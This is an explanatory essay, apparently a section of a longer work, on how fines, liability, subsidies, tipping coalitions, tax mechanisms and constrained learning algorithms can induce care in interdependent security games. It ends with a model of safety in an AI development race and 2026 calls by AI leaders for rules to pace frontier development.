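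False accusations would also weaken a fine meant to change behaviour, because its deterrent effect depends on how much more likely an agent is to be fined when careless than when careful. With Vasconcelos and colleagues' figures, carelessness saves 0.1 and a fine costs 0.3, so the fine deters carelessness only if that difference is more than 33 percentage points. A group that fines 60% of careless agents and 30% of careful ones gives agents no reason to be careful, even though it catches most offenders.

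Language-model agents may prefer to leave enforcement to an authority. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had such agents discuss and propose rules for their own group in 30 runs. In one of the games, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The agents proposed many penalties, but never proposed that members punish one another at their own expense. They always left the penalty to the simulation or to an overseer.

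## Rules and limits set from outside the group

The fine an outside authority needs to make agents careful may be tiny or almost as large as the full cost of care. Temporary pressure can be enough if the group has a careful equilibrium it hasn't reached, but the pressure has to be permanent if no such equilibrium exists. If care costs the agents more than it saves them even when they all take it, a rule requiring it makes them worse off and could be justified only by preventing harm to people outside the group.

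### The smallest fine that works

In the two-airline game where protection costs 185, an airline whose rival is unprotected saves 5 by also going unprotected. If the rival is protected, protection is already cheaper. A charge of slightly more than 5 on unprotected airlines therefore makes protection the cheaper choice whatever the rival does.

This example applies a formula from Kunreuther and Heal, in which the fine must exceed the cost of protection minus what protection is worth to an agent when nobody else has it. With ten airlines, the required fine falls to just over 4.1. (Their ten-airline example puts the value of protection at 80.9, apparently a misprint for the 180.9 they calculate earlier, and so overstates the fine by 100.) On a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the others, the fine rises to 108 with ten machines and 184 with fifty, which is nearly the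 full price of protection.

If protection costs 185, the authority could drop the charge once both airlines have protected themselves, because neither would gain by stopping. If it costs 230, a fine above 50 would get both to protect themselves, but they would stop again unless a fine of at least 30 stayed in place permanently. A subsidy of the same size would affect their choices in the same way, but the authority would have to pay it to every agent that complied, whereas it rarely has to collect a fine that works.

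Geng and colleagues do not calculate fines for their degrading-system game, but their condition for stable care implies one. In a group of *k*, a careless act saves a member more now than it loses later once the group is too large. The expected fine has to cover the difference:

$$F > \frac{c\,[\,k - r_A - \gamma(r_A - r_B)\,]}{k}$$

The table uses the earlier values of $r_A$ = 3, $r_B$ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and gives fines as a share of *c*, the cost of a careful act.

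| Group size | Expected fine that keeps a careful group careful | Expected fine that makes care pay when everyone else is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The last column is higher because a lone careful member of a degraded group gives up *c*, gets back only its own share of the pool, and cannot repair the system without the others. An authority that fines a careless group of six 0.2*c* per careless act would therefore not change the group's behavior, although the same fine would have kept a careful group careful. In very large groups, the fines needed in both cases approach *c*.

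These are expected fines, so the actual fine has to be larger if some careless acts go unnoticed. If inspectors catch half of them, the 0.2*c* fine has to rise to 0.4*c*, and if they catch one in ten, to 2*c*.

For agents that learn from experience, a frequent small fine works better than a rare but enormous one, although in theory the two are equally effective if their average is the same. An unprotected airline pays an average of 6 per period whether it is fined 12 every other period or 6,000 once in a thousand periods. A learner would soon notice the smaller fine, but it would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 periods without paying the larger one. Like the disaster it is meant to prevent, the larger fine may be too rare for agents to learn from, and some could not afford to pay it. An authority dealing with such agents therefore does better to spend money on inspections than to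 raise the fine.

### Charging for damage instead of carelessness

An authority could instead make agents pay for the harm they cause, without having to work out the right fine. If an unprotected airline had to compensate its protected rival for bombs in transferred bags, going without protection would cost it 300 instead of 200, so it would buy protection at any price below 300.

The difficulty with liability is proving who caused the damage. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months of forensic work to find out which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. Courts have also limited this kind of liability. Kunreuther and Heal cite an American ruling under which someone who negligently starts a fire must compensate the owner of the building where it began, but not the neighbours it spreads to. On the power-supply rack, a trip results from many sprints at once, so there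 may be no single culprit.

Insurance has a similar problem. An insurer that covers only airline A would cut A's premium by 180 for installing protection, which costs A 185, because bags from an unprotected B could still destroy the plane. A single insurer for both airlines could require both to install protection and cut each premium by 200. But insurance can also make matters worse if the insurer cannot check what its customers do. They may stop taking care because they expect compensation, and the careful equilibrium may disappear.

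### Getting a few agents to start

An authority may not need to pressure everyone. In a 2004 paper on a more general model, Kunreuther and Heal define a critical coalition as a group of agents whose switch to protection makes it worthwhile for all the others to switch too, an effect economists call tipping.

In one example, three airlines each face a loss of 1,000 if a bomb explodes on one of their own planes. Airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others because, if unprotected, it has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of them, compared with 10% for airlines 1 and 2.

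| | Airlines 1 and 2 (each) | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | 85 | 200 |
| Value of protection when no other airline has it | 63 | 162 |
| Expected cost when nobody has protection | 433 | 352 |

At first, no airline buys protection, because it costs each one more than it is worth. If airline 3 has to install it, its bags stop endangering the other two, and protection becomes worth at least 90 to each of them. Both then buy it at 85, and all three airlines are better off. If airline 2 had to pay 95 instead, it would buy protection only after airline 1 did, because protection would then be worth 100 to it. Kunreuther and Heal call such a chain of purchases cascading.

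A regulator that doesn't want to use force could pay airline 3 the difference of 38. Paying every airline its own difference would cost 82. Airlines 1 and 2 could also pay airline 3 themselves, since each would save 348.

Kunreuther and Heal show that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the smallest critical coalition can be found by ranking agents by how much danger each creates for the others, then adding them from the top until the rest would follow. They also claim that the smallest coalition is always the cheapest to pay, but their proof shows only the weaker result that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. Suppose protection costs 75 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 199 for airline 3. Winning over airline 3 would then take a payment of 37. Winning over the other two would take only 24 in total, 12 each, and airline 3 would follow because protection would now be worth 200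 to it. A regulator should therefore compare the payments different coalitions require as well as the number of agents in them.

Tipping is possible only where one agent's care makes care more worthwhile for others, so it cannot happen with vaccination against a disease that spreads only from person to person. Tipping also requires that losses not accumulate, as when a plane can blow up only once. If each bomb did separate damage, protection would be worth 200 to airline 3 whatever the other airlines did, so their choices could not change its decision.

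Kearns and Ortiz's simulated airlines tipped in this way, but airlines that learned only from their own disasters would respond much more slowly. In the three-airline example, airline 1 would have to notice that its chance of receiving a bomb from the others had fallen from 37% to 10%. With realistic probabilities, gathering the evidence might take decades.

### When agents can opt out

Fines require an authority that agents cannot escape. In mechanism design, economists look for rules that lead self-interested agents to produce a chosen result, and they study whether agents would accept such rules voluntarily.

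Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, designed a tax for users who each choose how much to spend on security. Each user proposes to a manager what everyone should spend and at what prices. The manager averages the spending proposals and taxes users whose proposals differ from their neighbour's. At equilibrium the proposals agree, total spending on security is best for the group, and each user pays the others in proportion to how much their spending protects it. The taxes and payments cancel out, so the manager needs no money of its own. But the scheme assumes that everyone takes part, for example because the government requires it.

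Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no tax scheme can guarantee all of the following in every security game: the best total spending, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit. A user that leaves the scheme still benefits from the security of those that stay, and they cannot exclude it from that benefit.

One of their counterexamples is a network with a central user whose security protects everyone. Suppose it has nine outer users, each unit of security costs *c*, and a user protected by *x* units has an expected loss of $e^{-x}$. The best plan is for the central user to buy all the security.

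| | Central user | Each outer user |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cost under the best plan, compared with no scheme | loses 1.40*c* | gains 0.90*c* |
| Payment needed to stay, or most it would pay to stay | needs 1.40*c* | would pay 0.011*c* |

The group would gain 6.7*c*, yet the outer users would together voluntarily pay only 0.1*c*, leaving a deficit of 1.3*c*. Each of them knows that if it left, the central user would still protect it and the other eight almost as well. A tax of 0.16*c* on each outer user would cover the payment and leave everyone at least as well off as before.

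To discourage users from leaving the scheme, the group could agree to abandon it if anyone left. This threat is not credible, because the remaining users would gain by continuing the scheme.

The result rules out a tax that works in every game, but some games do have one. In some of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, users depend more on others' security than on their own. A user that left would have to protect itself while the others relied on it, so users have good reason to stay. The schemes had most trouble in highly interdependent systems, which are also the ones where a group gains most from better security. In those systems, somebody has to supply either money or compulsion. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a mandate works only if the authority can monitor users accurately and credibly threaten to punish them.

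### Limits built into the learners

A designer could instead build the limit into the way agents learn. Each agent would still pursue its own reward, but only through behaviours that keep a shared danger below a set level.

The obvious way to keep agents within a limit set from outside is to subtract a penalty from every agent's reward whenever the danger occurs. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show why this can fail. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. Each receives 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they choose differently. The danger occurs only when both choose 2, and the limit allows this at most half the time.

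Within the limit, the two agents do best when each chooses act 2 about 71% of the time, which earns 3.09 on average. No penalty leads them to do this. If the penalty is below 1, both always choose act 2, so the danger occurs every time. If it is above 1, both always choose act 1, which is safe but earns only 3. At exactly 1, the two outcomes look equally good and the agents may settle on either. The standard method selects this penalty, so it can produce agents that constantly break the limit.

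Alatur and colleagues' own method avoids penalties but makes agents take turns to learn. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, removed the turns. Each agent sees the state of the system, its own acts and rewards, and a danger signal that is the same for everyone. It learns as follows:

1. It estimates from recent experience how much danger the group is causing.
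2. If the estimate is within the limit, less a safety margin, it adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. Otherwise, it adjusts its behaviour to reduce the danger.
3. Either way, a pull towards its behaviour at the start of the round keeps the changes small, so that the other agents' learning isn't thrown off.
4. After many such adjustments, it picks one of the recent behaviours that met the limit and starts a new round from there.

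Jordan and colleagues prove that at some point in this process the agents come close to a constrained equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone without breaking the limit. The amount of experience needed grows with the seventh power of the accuracy, so halving the error can take up to 128 times as much. The limit applies to average danger, and agents can exceed it during a round before they correct themselves. Such overshoots would be acceptable for network delays but not for a disaster that can happen only once.

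The proof has demanding conditions. The agents must already be behaving safely when they start. The game must be a potential game, meaning that whenever any agent changes its behaviour, a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. All the agents must run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may count as implicit coordination. They must also all make the same random pick in step 4, which requires a shared signal. Independent companies would have to agree on all this beforehand. An agent whose developer removed the limit could earn more by leaving the others to reduce the danger.

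Someone also has to choose the limit, and the learners will keep to a bad one as closely as a good one. One of Jordan and colleagues' tests has two, four or eight factories that can produce cleanly for a profit of 2 or dirtily for a profit of 4. If any factory produces dirtily, the next period is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4. The constraint is a minimum level of total production, which limits how often factories may choose clean production, the careful option. The learners settled on behaviour that roughly met this constraint, which shows that the method can make agents keep to a shared limit, even one that works against careful behaviour.

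### Rules for a race between AI developers

A rule can also do harm by requiring precautions where they aren't worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this for companies or countries racing to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and works *s* times as fast. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability $p_r$ of losing everything it has earned in a disaster. Developers tend to copy those that earn more.

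If the race is short, the prize matters far more than income along the way. Two unsafe developers then earn *s* times as much per round as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − $p_r$. Safety is better for them as a group when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

Safe developers get almost nothing when they race against unsafe ones, however, so imitation favours safety only at a higher risk, when $p_r$ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the model gives these results:

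| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for developers as a group | What imitation favours | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers average payoffs |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises average payoffs |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions when a race has more than two developers, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. In a long race, income earned during the race matters more, and developers mostly act safely without being forced. Han and colleagues find that close monitoring can reduce payoffs in long races when the risk of disaster is low, because it discourages risks worth taking.

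The case against regulation at low risk relies on the model measuring welfare only by the developers' earnings. At a 20% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 20% more on average than two safe ones, so a safety rule lowers welfare by this measure. If a disaster also hurt the public, that harm could easily outweigh the developers' gain. The top row of the table is therefore weak evidence against regulating a technology whose accidents might affect everyone.

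The bottom row doesn't apply to independent learners either. In a short race against an unsafe rival, a developer that switches to safety on its own gives up nearly all chance of the prize. Carelessness therefore remains an equilibrium even above 78%, unless disaster is almost certain, and developers that learn only from their own results could stay careless. A rule could still help them by getting them all to switch at once.

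The sanction also has to be large enough, relative to the prize, to change behavior. In the model, a developer caught skipping precautions loses only that round's income. In one of Han and colleagues' short races, the prize is worth 100 per round and ordinary income is at most 4, so the penalty would barely change the incentive even if detection were certain. An effective rule for such a race would have to limit speed directly or put the prize at risk.

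Some AI developers have asked for rules of this kind. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation for the leading developers, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation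 to serve itself, for instance through requirements that only established companies can afford. Developers stuck in a careless equilibrium would have an honest reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, but developers that wanted to keep rivals out would also have reason to ask for one. Their support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of their motives. A more important question is whether the rule costs a small newcomer proportionately more than it costs them.
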